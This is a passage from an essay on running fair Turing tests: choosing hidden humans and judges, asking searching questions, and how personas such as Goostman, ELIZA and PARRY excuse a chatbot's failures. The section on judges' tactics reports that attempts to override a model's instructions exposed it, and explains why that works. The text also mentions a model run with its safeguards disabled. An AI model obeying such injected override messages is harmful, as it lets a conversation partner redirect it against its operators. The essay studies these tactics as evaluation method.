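Another possible reason is that the students were better matched with the machine. Its persona was a young person interested in internet culture, close in age to the students but about twenty years younger than the average online worker. In the online games, a judge might therefore have been comparing a slangy teenage persona with a middle-aged person who wrote in full sentences. A judge who associated careful prose with chatbots would tend to pick the persona as the human. Jones and Bergen did not test this explanation, and the two groups of judges differed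 in other ways. An experimenter could test it by giving the same judges hidden humans of different ages.

Common ground had its limits in any case, since the students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### What organisers should specify about the hidden humans

The organisers should say where they found the hidden humans and how many games each one played. A few people playing many games can bias the result, because one uncommunicative volunteer may lose every game they play. The organisers should preferably use many people for a few games each, drawn from the same community as the judges so that the judges can use their shared background. The hidden humans should not have read the machine's prompt or practised against the machine, unless the organisers want to test trained opponents and say so.

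If the machine plays a character, at least some of the hidden humans should share the traits that excuse its mistakes. For Goostman, that would mean children of about 13 who write English as a second language. The organisers should publish each hidden human's age and first language along with the verdicts. They should also decide how to handle typing speed and the length of answers. Delaying the machine's replies is a fair way to prevent judges from identifying it by speed alone.

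The instructions need to tell hidden humans that their job is to help the judge make the right choice. "Be yourself" is not enough, because someone can be themselves and give one-word answers. Organisers also should not tell people to withhold personal information that judges are free to ask for. If privacy is a concern, organisers can let people give only a first name and refuse to name their street or employer, and tell the judges about this rule so that a refusal doesn't look suspicious.

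Paying people is the simplest way to make them care. Wellyanto and colleagues gave the genuine player $5 whenever the judge was right, which rewards the behaviour Turing wanted. Payment could backfire if people overact. Judges in the 2024 experiment often called a partner an AI because the partner seemed to be forcing a persona, and some of those partners were real people. A few practice games would help the hidden humans relax, and comparing paid and unpaid players would show whether the money improves their chances of being judged human.

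Organisers can check the hidden humans by having them play some games against ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. They should decide beforehand how often the humans must win, say in three games out of four. If the humans win less often than that, either they or the judges aren't good enough at the task, and a better machine's victory over them would prove very little.

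## Who should judge

A gullible judge helps a machine just as a dull hidden human does. Turing nevertheless wanted average judges who were not experts on machines. He gave no reason, but a good one is that a specialist who had studied a program could identify it immediately from a stock phrase, even if it conversed well.

Critics reply that ordinary people are far too easy to fool. Each side is right about a different claim. Ordinary people are the right judges of whether a machine can pass for human in everyday life. But a group of experts who can reliably tell it from a human refutes the claim that nobody can, however many other people it fools.

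### The ELIZA effect

The classic evidence that people are easy to fool comes from ELIZA, which Weizenbaum usually ran with a script that imitated a psychotherapist. If someone types "I am unhappy", the program can match the words "I am" and respond with a question about how long the person has been unhappy. It would do the same with almost any words after "I am". The user supplies the meaning, because people normally assume that a reply is relevant and look for an interpretation that fits. This is especially easy when the program imitates a therapist who answers with questions.

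Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The ELIZA effect is therefore not quite the same as a wrong verdict in a Turing test, since people can confide in a machine without believing it is human. Test organisers also tell judges to expect a machine, a warning that ELIZA's first users did not have.

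Even with that warning, judges picked ELIZA as the human in about a fifth of Jones and Bergen's three-party games. The ELIZA effect can't explain all of these mistakes, some of which were probably careless clicks. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, some judges took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI. They assumed that only an uncooperative human would answer so poorly, a mistake that requires some knowledge of modern chatbots. This differs from the ELIZA effect because the judges did not credit the program with understanding.

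### Hayes and Ford's objection

The artificial intelligence researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a more general objection in 1995. Turing's rules hardly mention the judge's abilities, yet the result depends on how perceptive and well informed the judge is. The test therefore measures the judge as much as the machine. If a machine's score rises, the machine may have improved or it may have met worse judges, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

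Warwick and Shah rejected the view, held by some, that the human judges are the test's "Achilles heel". They argued that the game tests whether people can distinguish a machine's conversation from a person's, so it needs human judges, and their mistakes are part of what the experimenter is studying. They hoped that future judges would learn from these mistakes which strategies to use or avoid, and that developers would learn how to build better systems for online shopping and teaching.

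This is a good defence of using human judges but a poor one of the 2014 announcement, which gave the program all the credit. If the experiment was a study of human fallibility, the ten wrong or unsure verdicts partly reflect the judges who gave them.

Warwick and Shah were already working on a sensible way to tell how much of a mistake was due to the judge and how much to the program, by asking new people to judge the same transcripts. If 50 people read a conversation in which the original judge took Goostman for a human, and 48 of them recognised the program, the original mistake would be due more to the judge, or to the strain of typing to two partners at once, than to anything Goostman wrote.

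### Thirty people who met Goostman once

The 30 judges at the Royal Society were volunteers, including actors and a professor of artificial intelligence. Some participants in the event travelled from as far away as the United States and Russia at their own expense.

Under Turing's 1952 rule, the professor should not have been a judge. Warwick and Shah stressed in the same paper that Turing "specifically stated" that the judges should not be experts in the field, but they did not explain the exception. If the exception made any difference, it made the test harder for Goostman, so it doesn't weaken their claim.

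It is less clear whether the other judges were average. People who give up part of a weekend to question chatbots are probably more interested in them than most people. They may know more about how chatbots fail or be keener to see one succeed, so the result applies most directly to people who volunteer for such events.

Because each judge met Goostman only once, the score also can't show how much the judges differed. One would expect ten of 30 judges to be fooled if Goostman had a one-in-three chance of fooling any given person, but also if it always fooled a third of people and never fooled the rest. The difference matters because in the second case two-thirds of the public could unmask the program every time. Only repeated games with the same judges could distinguish the two cases.

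The judges' verdicts on the other four programs offer a partial substitute. If all the judges were equally able, the chance that one of them would identify all five programs is the product of the five success rates:

(20/30) × (22/30) × (24/30) × (26/30) × (28/30) ≈ 0.32.

About nine or ten of the 30 judges should then have caught every program. If many more did, a few gullible judges must have made most of the mistakes.

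No one can tell from the panel whether expertise helps a judge, because it had only one professor of artificial intelligence, who gave one verdict on Goostman.

### Does expertise help?

Ordinary familiarity with AI seems to help judges very little, since it did not consistently predict accuracy in Jones and Bergen's experiment. But *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) notes that the participants rated their own knowledge. Few of these students and online workers are likely to have studied such systems professionally, so the finding is about differences among lay people and leaves open how well experts would do.

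Regular use of chatbots didn't help judges much in Finland either. Segersven and Henttonen recruited volunteers through Tampere University's participant database, and 83% reported using language models at least once a month, including nearly half who used them every week. Only 17 of the 33 judges who reached a decision were right. Chatbot users may learn to recognise the polite, well-organised style of an assistant, which a model avoids when playing a character.

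Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. Three tasks were mainly about language: writing captions for pictures, associating one word with another, and holding a conversation. The other three were about vision, such as naming the main colour in a picture.

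They call these tests "Turing-like". In most of them, the judge saw a single finished answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Unlike the judge in Turing's own test, this judge could not ask questions and had no second partner for comparison.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 preprint of the study, reports that judges in the conversation task recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. The average was about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither the judges' sex or education nor telling them that half of the answers came from people made a significant difference. Judges in the laboratory did slightly better at the conversation task than those online.

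Thirty-three AI experts took the same language tests and recognised machines more often than the other judges did. A judge can catch more machines by being more suspicious, but would then also mistake more people for machines. The experts were not significantly worse at recognising people, so at least part of their advantage was probably real skill. With only 33 experts, though, a modest increase in suspicion could have gone undetected, and experts may not have the same advantage in a live interview.

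*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also mentions studies in which AI experts detected machine-written text. Prose gives a reader more to examine than a few short messages do, but the two findings agree.

Judges need the right sort of expertise. The psychiatrists who judged PARRY knew a great deal about patients but did no better than chance at telling the program from a real patient. Jones and Bergen's students did better than the online workers, perhaps because they knew the campus where the hidden humans studied. A judge can have such local knowledge without a computer science degree, and a computer scientist might lack it.

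Training judges is cheaper than recruiting experts, but a short course does not seem to be enough. Zhang and colleagues gave some judges practice trials, told them after each one whether they were right, and then tested them without feedback. Their accuracy improved slightly, from 57.5% to 62% in one of the vision tasks, for example, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The practice was brief, with about 40 examples in the captioning task, and the judges only read or looked at finished answers. Longer practice at interviewing might help more.

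The same team got a very different result from a live three-party test. A judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through a mobile app that allowed between one and 20 exchanges. The judges were right every time, even when the people tried to imitate machines. The model sometimes refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI program, which revealed its identity. In a follow-up with 28 people and 188 games, the team used a LLaMA model with its safeguards disabled. The judges made some mistakes, but fewer as the conversations grew longer.

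The live and passive tests differed in several ways, so the chance to ask questions may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 57% isn't a reliable estimate of how well people do in a real interview.

### Machines as judges

Software judges might address Hayes and Ford's concerns, because they don't get bored or feel sorry for a 13-year-old, and anyone can run them again on the same transcript. Zhang and colleagues reported that even simple AI judges outperformed people. Most of these were *support vector machines*, programs that learn from labelled examples how to separate two classes. The researchers first converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning.

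| Judge in the conversation task | What it judged | Humans recognised | Machines recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without training | Conversations | 66% | 47% |
| Trained classifier | Single sentences | 65% | 67% |
| ChatGPT, shown one labelled example | Conversations | 59% | 56% |

The classifier's result is impressive because it saw only one sentence at a time, but it had learnt from thousands of labelled examples, while the people had seen none. Given only as many examples as the people in the training experiment had received, it did about as well as they did in the conversation task. It did slightly worse than people when judging a system missing from its training data. The last comparison is the most relevant to a Turing test, where the machine is usually new.

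People and classifiers also seem to rely on different clues. People judged conversations between two copies of Blenderbot, an older chatbot, to be human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two real people. Blenderbot was the hardest system for the human judges to detect and the easiest for the classifier.

General-purpose chatbots have been much worse judges than trained classifiers. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots tried to tell humans from AI. They identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. If each test included at least one AI participant, the chatbots caught at most about 3% of the AI participants, whereas a judge who tossed a coin would catch about half. A score that low suggests that the chatbots strongly tended to call everyone human, not just that they couldn't tell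 the difference.

Models that process speech show similar biases. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine of them judged recorded dialogues correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several labelled most dialogues as human, while another was strongly biased towards labelling them as machine.

Specialised detectors can be far more accurate. Jabarian and Imas tested four on a large collection of human and machine writing, and one of them, Pangram, almost never mistook one for the other. It largely maintained its performance on passages of fewer than 50 words. They tested written text rather than typed conversation, so a detector would need a separate trial before anyone relied on it for chat.

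But even a perfect detector could not replace the human judge, because Turing's question was whether a person could tell, and a detector might identify a machine from word frequencies that no reader would notice. Organisers could sensibly run a detector on the transcripts as an additional check and publish its result separately. If the detector identifies the machine and the judges don't, the machine's messages differ from a person's in a way that people don't notice.

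### Choosing and preparing a panel

The best solution to the dispute over experts is to recruit two panels and report their results separately. The first should consist of ordinary adults, and the organisers should say where they recruited these judges and what the judges knew about chatbots. The second should consist of people who have shown that they can do the task, such as by reliably identifying machines in earlier games. A job title is a poor substitute because no one knows much about which experts do well. A machine that fools only the first panel can pass for human among ordinary people, but its makers can't claim that people are unable to tell it from a human.

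Organisers should exclude anyone who has seen the machine's earlier transcripts or helped to prepare its material. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) compared people with GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges of written answers. It excluded people who had taken part in an earlier related study, and those who had taken the test that supplied the human answers for the comparison with GPT-5.

Both panels need to practise with the software, as Temtsin's judges did, so that nobody loses a game by overlooking the second message box. They should practise with a different machine from the one in the test, so that they don't learn how the test machine tends to reply. Experienced judges can also get feedback after each practice game, but lay judges probably shouldn't get much, because with enough feedback they would no longer be lay judges.

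Judges should be paid for correct verdicts, as they were by Wellyanto and colleagues. The Finnish volunteers instead took part in a raffle for four €50 gift cards, which gave them a reason to volunteer but no particular reason to judge correctly. It is unclear how much paying for correct verdicts improves accuracy, so it would be useful to pay a randomly chosen group of judges a flat fee and compare their accuracy with that of the others.

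The number of judges is more important than the number of games, because verdicts from the same person are not independent. If *J* judges play *k* games each, their results are worth roughly

*J* × *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent games. Here ρ measures how similar one judge's verdicts tend to be. It is zero if all judges are equally easy to fool, and one if each judge is either always right or always wrong. The table shows what 100 games are worth if ρ is 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration.

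| Judges | Games each | Equivalent independent games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 25 | 4 | 77 |
| 10 | 10 | 53 |

*Beyond pass or fail* used the safest arrangement, with 1,904 people in one comparison and 1,920 in the other, each giving a single judgement. Zhang and colleagues' judges gave about 38 each, so at the same ρ their 72,191 judgements would carry as much information as about 15,000 independent ones. That is still plenty, but a small experiment that lost the same proportion would have too few.

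Organisers can rarely recruit thousands of people for a live test, but 100 judges per panel is realistic. Each judge should play one scored game against the machine being tested and perhaps another against ELIZA, in random order. The organisers should decide in advance whether to exclude judges who choose ELIZA as the human, so that they can't remove inconvenient verdicts after seeing the results. If lay judges are right half the time and experienced judges 70% of the time, about 93 games per panel give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If experienced judges are right only 60% of the time, each panel needs nearly 390 games.

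## Free and searching questions

Even an expert judge will learn little about a machine by asking it about the weather, so the choice of questions matters as much as the choice of judge. Organisers can weaken the questioning by limiting the topics, or by allowing every topic but encouraging the judges to chat politely.

A conversation is *unrestricted* if the judge may raise any topic. *Adversarial questioning* means asking questions chosen to expose a machine. A test can have one without the other. A judge who is free to raise any topic but only chats about football, holidays and the weather has hardly tested anything, while a judge restricted to Shakespeare can still ask adversarial questions, such as whether Hamlet was taller than his castle. Turing wanted both, since he let his jurors ask anything and challenge the machine as a barrister might.

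### One topic and no trickery

The first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, allowed neither free nor searching questions. Shieber (1994), who refereed the contest, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The prize committee knew that no program had a chance of passing Turing's own test, so it added two rules. The first limited the judges to a single topic for each program and each hidden human. The second required them to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

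The committee found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement. They spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people, ranked all eight from least to most human, and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The programs' topics included burgundy wines, dry martinis and problems in relationships, and the two people talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing.

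Both people had better average rankings than any of the programs. But five of the ten judges classified the winning program, written by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Judges classified the other five programs as human in only three of 50 verdicts.

Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which, as Shieber pointed out, is a style and not a topic. Nonsensical replies therefore suited his program, though they would have counted as failures in one meant to discuss burgundy. Shieber considered this an artful way round the rules and thought Weintraub deserved to win.

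At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber told him that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade that too. The judges therefore could not use either method that the program's author would have chosen.

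The referees had trouble deciding what counted as trickery. One suggestion was to allow anything a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether Washington had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Asking whether Washington had many marmosets seemed odd. Asking whether its zoo had many seemed acceptable, although that might also count as a question about marmosets rather than about Washington.

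Limiting the topic did not make the task simpler either. A judge asked Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare, while the referees wondered whether the question was allowed. A program would have needed to know about New York politics to answer it. Shieber compared the topic rule to limiting Charles Babbage's calculating machine to even numbers, which would not have made it easier to build.

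The ban on trickery helped the programs more, because it stopped judges from checking whether a partner had understood them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that unspoken limits on the judges' questions often lead to "drastic overestimation" of computer systems.

The contest later dropped the topic rule. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, programs entered in 1997 and 1998 had to be prepared to talk about anything. CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, had strong prepared opinions about President Clinton and a couple he had welcomed to the White House the night before. Such a program can do well in an unrestricted conversation if the judge lets it lead.

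### How searching the questions were in 2014

Warwick and Shah were right that their event was much freer than the 1991 contest. They set no topics and asked only for courtesy, which does not rule out difficult questions. But they also warned the judges that a partner might be a child or might not speak English well. This gave the judges good reason to keep their questions simple and forgive strange answers. Nobody knows how much difference the warning made, because every judge received it.

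Most of the judges whom Goostman fooled or left unsure questioned it gently. In one game that Warwick and Shah published, the judge asked for its height, weight, sex, age and qualifications. Goostman avoided the question about its weight with a story about its grandfather, and the judge moved on. Another judge started by remarking that it probably wouldn't rain any more that day.

Almost any answer will do when a judge asks about something like height. Goostman said it was 5 feet 4 inches tall, and the judge had no way to check. A searching question has an answer that the judge can recognise as right or wrong, or leads to a second question that has one.

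The other 20 judges may have pressed harder. Warwick and Shah wrote in their 2016 paper that conversational systems "can now deal with unrestricted questioning", but this is true only if "deal with" means give some reply.

### A shoebox, a camel and an ant

Aaronson tested this in June 2014 with questions that a small child could answer. He first asked the online version of Goostman which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. It replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. He then asked how many legs a camel has, and it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It said a millipede has two legs, adding that "Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five". When Aaronson asked it to be straightforward and tell him how many legs an ant has, it repeated its answer about the camel word for word.

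One of Aaronson's readers asked the program how many eyes it had and also got "Something between 2 and 4". A bored teenager making jokes could have given any one of these replies, but the repeated answer is much harder to explain that way. The program was probably responding only to the words "how many".

The program failed differently on longer questions. When Aaronson asked whether Turing had failed to foresee judges who wouldn't ask commonsense questions, it repeated much of his sentence with a few words changed, garbled the grammar, and broke off with "Oooh. Anything else?" In *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber matched this and other replies from the conversation to ELIZA's tricks.

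The program did give a sensible answer when Aaronson mentioned ELIZA, calling it a "break-thru" and later chatbots "weak parodies". Its makers could easily have predicted that someone would bring up ELIZA, but not every pair of objects that a judge might ask it to compare. A thousand familiar objects make 499,500 pairs, and the judge can ask which is heavier or softer as well as which is bigger. A program that represents the sizes of things can work out which is bigger, but one that relies on prepared lines has to dodge the question. The failures are therefore evidence of how the program produced its replies, whereas a spelling mistake or an odd joke would be weak evidence of that.

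Aaronson's first question closely resembles the one about Washington and the breadbasket, so the 1991 referees would probably have disallowed it.

Aaronson may not have had the latest version, but the one he used was clearly closely related to the one at the Royal Society, since "I forgot to ask you where you are from" and "Oooh. Anything else?" appear in both his conversation and the contest transcripts. This does not prove that the contest version would have failed the same questions.

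### Pronoun questions and why they stopped working

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had already proposed a more systematic set of commonsense questions, called *Winograd schemas* after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Each is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers their history.

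The best-known example begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The question is what is too large, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase. People hardly notice that the sentence is ambiguous, because they know how objects fit into containers.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will therefore be right half the time, as will any other program that ignores the word that changes. The rules also exclude sentences that a program could solve from how often words occur together. A sentence in which a race car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" would not qualify, since "race car" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

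Levesque wanted a test that was easy to mark and hard to cheat. Unlike a contestant in Turing's game, the machine does not have to pretend to be anyone, and it cannot avoid a question by changing the subject. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop the challenge, cited Goostman's supposed victory as an example of what can go wrong when organisers try to apply Turing's criteria.

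For several years the questions worked well. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' page, reports that the best entry in their 2016 contest got 58% right, too low a score for a prize. In May 2019 a system based on a language model reached 72.5% on a standard collection of 273 questions, and by November another had reached 90.1%. A program that is right 58% of the time has about a 7% chance of answering five questions in a row correctly, compared with 59% for a program that is right 90% of the time.

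Language models have since mastered these questions, but this did not settle whether they had common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 2011 that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one type of problem without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that he was right. In *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada (2024) found that language models that did well on Winograd schemas did relatively poorly at interpreting some pronouns in ordinary text that people had assumed were easier.

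A judge who asked Goostman about the trophy in 2014 would probably have exposed it, but would learn almost nothing from the same question now, partly because the example is so famous that it may appear many times in a model's training text. Judges need new questions as the machines change, and good ones take time to prepare. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, produced about three schemas an hour. He later wrote another 60 and kept them unpublished, a sensible precaution if questions are to be reused.

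### What judges ask when they can ask anything

Most judges don't prepare such questions. Jones and Bergen classified what the judges did in their five-minute games, and often put one game into several categories.

| What the judge did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the partner was human | 19% |
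| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the screen layout | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning | 12% |

Turing's sample questions about arithmetic and chess belong in the last row. A judge who asked such questions would have been unusual in these experiments, though nothing prevented participants from asking them.

Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as nonsense, or tried to override the machine's instructions. Both tactics were fairly rare. Trying to override the instructions may work because a language model receives both its instructions and the judge's messages as text, so it may treat a message as a new instruction, while a person would simply find it odd. Nonsense may take the model outside the kinds of conversation it has learnt to imitate.

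But Jones and Bergen did not assign these tactics to anyone. The judges who tried them may have been better at the task in general, and might have done equally well with other questions. An experimenter could test this by telling randomly chosen judges to use the tactics and comparing their accuracy with that of the rest.

Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least effective for identifying a machine. People have written so much about love, for example, that a language model asked what it feels like to be in love has plenty of descriptions to imitate.

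Verdicts tended to be most accurate when judges mentioned how directly a partner had handled questions, or that the partner didn't know something. One judge decided a partner was human because the partner lacked knowledge "that any AI should know". A judge in 1991 used similar reasoning about Cynthia Clay, deciding that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Three of the ten judges took her for a computer. Extensive knowledge was a poor clue in 1991 because the programs knew very little about anything. It is a better clue now that language models know more than any individual person, although a model can pretend to be ignorant.

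GPT-4.5 won nearly three-quarters of its games in this experiment, mostly against judges who were making conversation. That is good evidence of how the model does when ordinary people choose the questions, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against judges who had prepared their questions and kept pressing for an answer.

### Asking hard questions fairly

A sound test should therefore leave the topics open and tell the judges to try to expose the machine, since most people who can ask anything will make small talk. Organisers should tell judges that they may ask trick questions, type nonsense, set small tasks and repeat a question until they get an answer. A courtesy rule can forbid insults and questions about private matters while still allowing all of this. Judges should also have time beforehand to try their questions on current machines and ordinary people, and keep the ones that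 people answer easily but machines don't.

One of Aaronson's readers suggested asking the partner to put a random first name into each reply. Aaronson thought this was an excellent idea, though simpler questions were enough to expose the chatbots of 2014. Most current language models would follow the instruction easily, so a judge who tried it on one beforehand would find that it was no longer useful.

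Several other readers thought Aaronson's questioning was unfair. One said Goostman was reasonably convincing if you chatted to it as you would to a boy from Odessa you had met on a language exchange website. Another argued that looking for a machine goes against the spirit of the test. He tried ordinary small talk instead, but the program still failed to tell him what the weather was like where it was. Aaronson replied that any mentally competent person who wanted to pass could do so easily, even if the judge made no attempt at normal conversation.

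This answers the complaint that hard questions are unfair to machines, but such questions may also make people look strange. A person asked how many legs a camel has may get annoyed, joke or refuse to answer, and the judge may mistake this for a chatbot's evasion. One reader wondered how many people Aaronson's supporters would have mistaken for machines if they had questioned them the same way. The confusion can also help a bad program. One of Jones and Bergen's judges chose ELIZA as the human, explaining, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

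The hidden humans need to know in advance that they may get silly questions and should answer them anyway. Asking both partners the same question also helps, because even an irritated person will usually show that they understood it, while a program like Goostman may not.

An experiment could test whether this is enough. Organisers could ask half the judges, chosen at random, to chat normally and the other half to question their partners as hard as they can. Each group should play some games against ELIZA and some against the machine under test. If hard questions mainly make the human partners look strange, the second group will pick ELIZA as the human more often than the first. If the questions work as intended, the second group will identify ELIZA as the machine at least as often as the first, and any improvement against the newer machine will show how much small talk had been helping it.

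## A character that excuses mistakes

A probing question exposes a machine only if the judge counts a bad answer against it. A persona can give the judge a reason not to, and several critics in 2014 thought Goostman's makers had presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, to excuse its failings.

### How the program worked

Nine days after the contest, Vladimir Veselov answered the critics in The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014) and described the program in general terms. Unlike chatbots such as Cleverbot, which learn from the people they talk to, Goostman came with "predetermined answers". It could also look up facts about countries and inventors in an encyclopaedia and do very simple arithmetic. When it had no answer, it redirected the conversation by asking a question. The "dialog controller" that the team improved for 2014 presumably decided when to do this, but Veselov's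 description in the press release is too brief to confirm it.

The magazine also asked the program 23 personal questions, and the replies show some of its patterns. When asked for its motto, Goostman replied, "Nah. Better tell me what is your motto." It answered a question about perfect happiness with the same sentence and a different ending. It named its guinea pig as both its current state of mind and its hero in real life. When asked what it considered the most overrated virtue, it answered, "It will surprise you, but I *do* think that the most overrated virtue." It had apparently pasted the end of the question into a prepared sentence that needed a complete statement.

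Demchenko, whom Veselov called the main author, wrote a story about the boy when the work began. The boy was from Odessa, which Veselov described as full of funny people, so the developers made him funny too. The broadcaster RFE/RL asked Veselov whether they had picked a teenager because people expect less skilful answers from one. Veselov said this "may have been part of the reasoning".

### One interview, line by line

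A game from the Friday afternoon shows the character at work. The judge asked Goostman six short questions.

| Question about | Goostman's reply | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 160 cm, or 5 feet 4 inches | Gives a prepared fact about the boy |
| Weight | Its grandfather taught it not to disclose "non-solicited information", so if people ask whether it has a watch, it never tells them the time. It also "forgot to ask" where the judge is from | Deflection, joke, question in return |
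| Sex | A young boy, and "not very ugly, by the way!" | Answer, joke |
| What it is aware of at this moment | It would rather not talk about it. What is the judge's profession? | Deflection, question in return |
| Age | "I'm a little boy 13 years old" | Answer that also supplies the excuse |
| Qualifications | "My qualifications? I'm not gonna tell you. Oooh. Anything else?" | Echo of the judge's word, deflection, stock phrase |

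Goostman answered the three questions that a form might ask and refused the other three. The joke about the watch is quite good but doesn't fit, because the judge had asked for the boy's weight. In the next reply, Goostman gave an unsolicited opinion of its own looks, which broke the rule it had just claimed always to follow.

The reply about qualifications is the most revealing. Goostman had said about half a minute earlier that it was 13. A real boy would have pointed out that he was still at school, and that answer would have suited the character well. Goostman instead gave a reply that works with almost any noun. When The Calvert Journal asked about its most treasured possession, it replied "My most treasured possession?" followed by the same refusal.

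The judge marked both Goostman and the hidden man as human. Warwick and Shah considered this "quite a feather in its cap", because the judge was an expert on machines or robotics. They also wrote that the judge ignored Goostman's questions at first but eventually gave in and responded. However, the judge answered neither question in the transcript they published. A likelier explanation for the verdict is that the judge never followed up on a refusal to answer. The hidden man's answers were no more informative. When the judge asked what he was aware of, he replied "a lot of things".

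Warwick and Shah attributed Goostman's success to three tactics: having a character, asking stock questions and making the occasional spelling mistake. They compared its habit of changing the subject to that of politicians in interviews.

Humour helped too, at least with one judge. In *Machine Humour*, Shah and Warwick (2016) discussed a game that Goostman opened by sending regards from its guinea pig, Bill, which they thought the judge took for a human touch. The same judge asked the hidden woman how many left hands she had, and she replied, "The same as right hands". The judge marked her as a machine and Goostman as "unsure". But jokes do not reliably hide a machine. Another program in the 2014 contest said it had poured milk over its breakfast instead of oil, and its judge identified it as a machine.

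Goostman revealed little of its official character. In the ten published games, it gave its age once and named Odessa twice, and no judge learned both facts. Of the six judges who marked it as human, two recorded it as a teenager, two as an adult and none as a child. The critics were therefore wrong if they imagined judges thinking "he's only 13" after each bad answer. The broken English and cheeky tone did more to excuse its mistakes, as did the organisers' warning that some hidden humans might be children or foreign.

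### The therapist and the paranoid patient

The technique was almost fifty years old. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) explained why he had made ELIZA play a psychotherapist. A psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one speaker can adopt "the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking.

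Weizenbaum later gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a similar example, which *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes. A psychiatrist can ask about San Francisco's fishing fleet without the patient wondering why such a clever man hasn't heard of it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* treats this as an explanation Weizenbaum came up with afterwards, but he had given essentially the same reason in 1967.

ELIZA also had stock phrases for messages that matched none of its rules. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* lists "please go on", "I see" and "tell me more". Goostman's "Well, let's go on though" serves the same purpose. The main difference is that ELIZA's therapist lets the user choose the subject, while Goostman kept trying to take over by asking about the judge's job and home town.

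The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY at Stanford University in the early 1970s. It played a 28-year-old post office clerk who bet on horses and believed the Mafia was after him. The program tracked values for fear, anger and mistrust. These rose when the interviewer said something threatening, and higher values made the program's replies more hostile. PARRY's persona made evasion and sudden changes of subject look like symptoms, much as ELIZA's made ignorance look like professional technique.

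Colby's team had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real patients by teleprinter. The team then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists, who did no better than chance at telling the program from the patients.

Colby's test was in one respect sounder than the 2014 test, because he compared PARRY with people who had the condition it was imitating. But the interviewers were conducting clinical interviews, not trying to expose a machine, and the judges who read the transcripts could not ask questions. Real paranoid patients may also refuse to answer, so the judges could learn little from a refusal.

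A computer scientist parodied the experiment by announcing a better program, which imitated a child with autism who did not speak. It needed no computer, only an electric typewriter that hummed while the interviewer typed questions. Experts could not distinguish its transcripts from those of real children. If a program imitates someone who says nothing, comparing it with real people of that kind does not make the test any harder.

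### What the character takes away from the judge

The critics' argument is that a persona like Goostman's removes the questions that would separate a person from a machine. It can be made more exact by asking how much a judge learns from a dodged question. The odds that the partner is the machine are multiplied by

P(dodge | machine) / P(dodge | person of the kind the partner seems to be).

Suppose a chatbot dodges a question about the French Revolution 80% of the time and an educated adult dodges it 5% of the time. One dodge then multiplies the odds that the partner is the machine by 16, so a judge who started at even odds should be 94% sure that it is. But a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language might dodge the same question 60% of the time. If the judge is comparing the machine with such a child, a dodge raises the odds by only a third, and the judge should be 57% sure. These percentages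 are invented, but the persona does make a useful question almost worthless for identifying the machine.

A dodge regains most of its value as evidence if the judge asks something 13-year-olds know, such as how many legs a camel has. If only 5% of them would dodge that question, a dodge again makes the judge 94% sure that the speaker is a machine. The persona therefore protects the machine when judges ask about politics, literature, work or unusual English words, but very little when they ask about everyday objects. Goostman handled such questions badly in its conversation with Aaronson.

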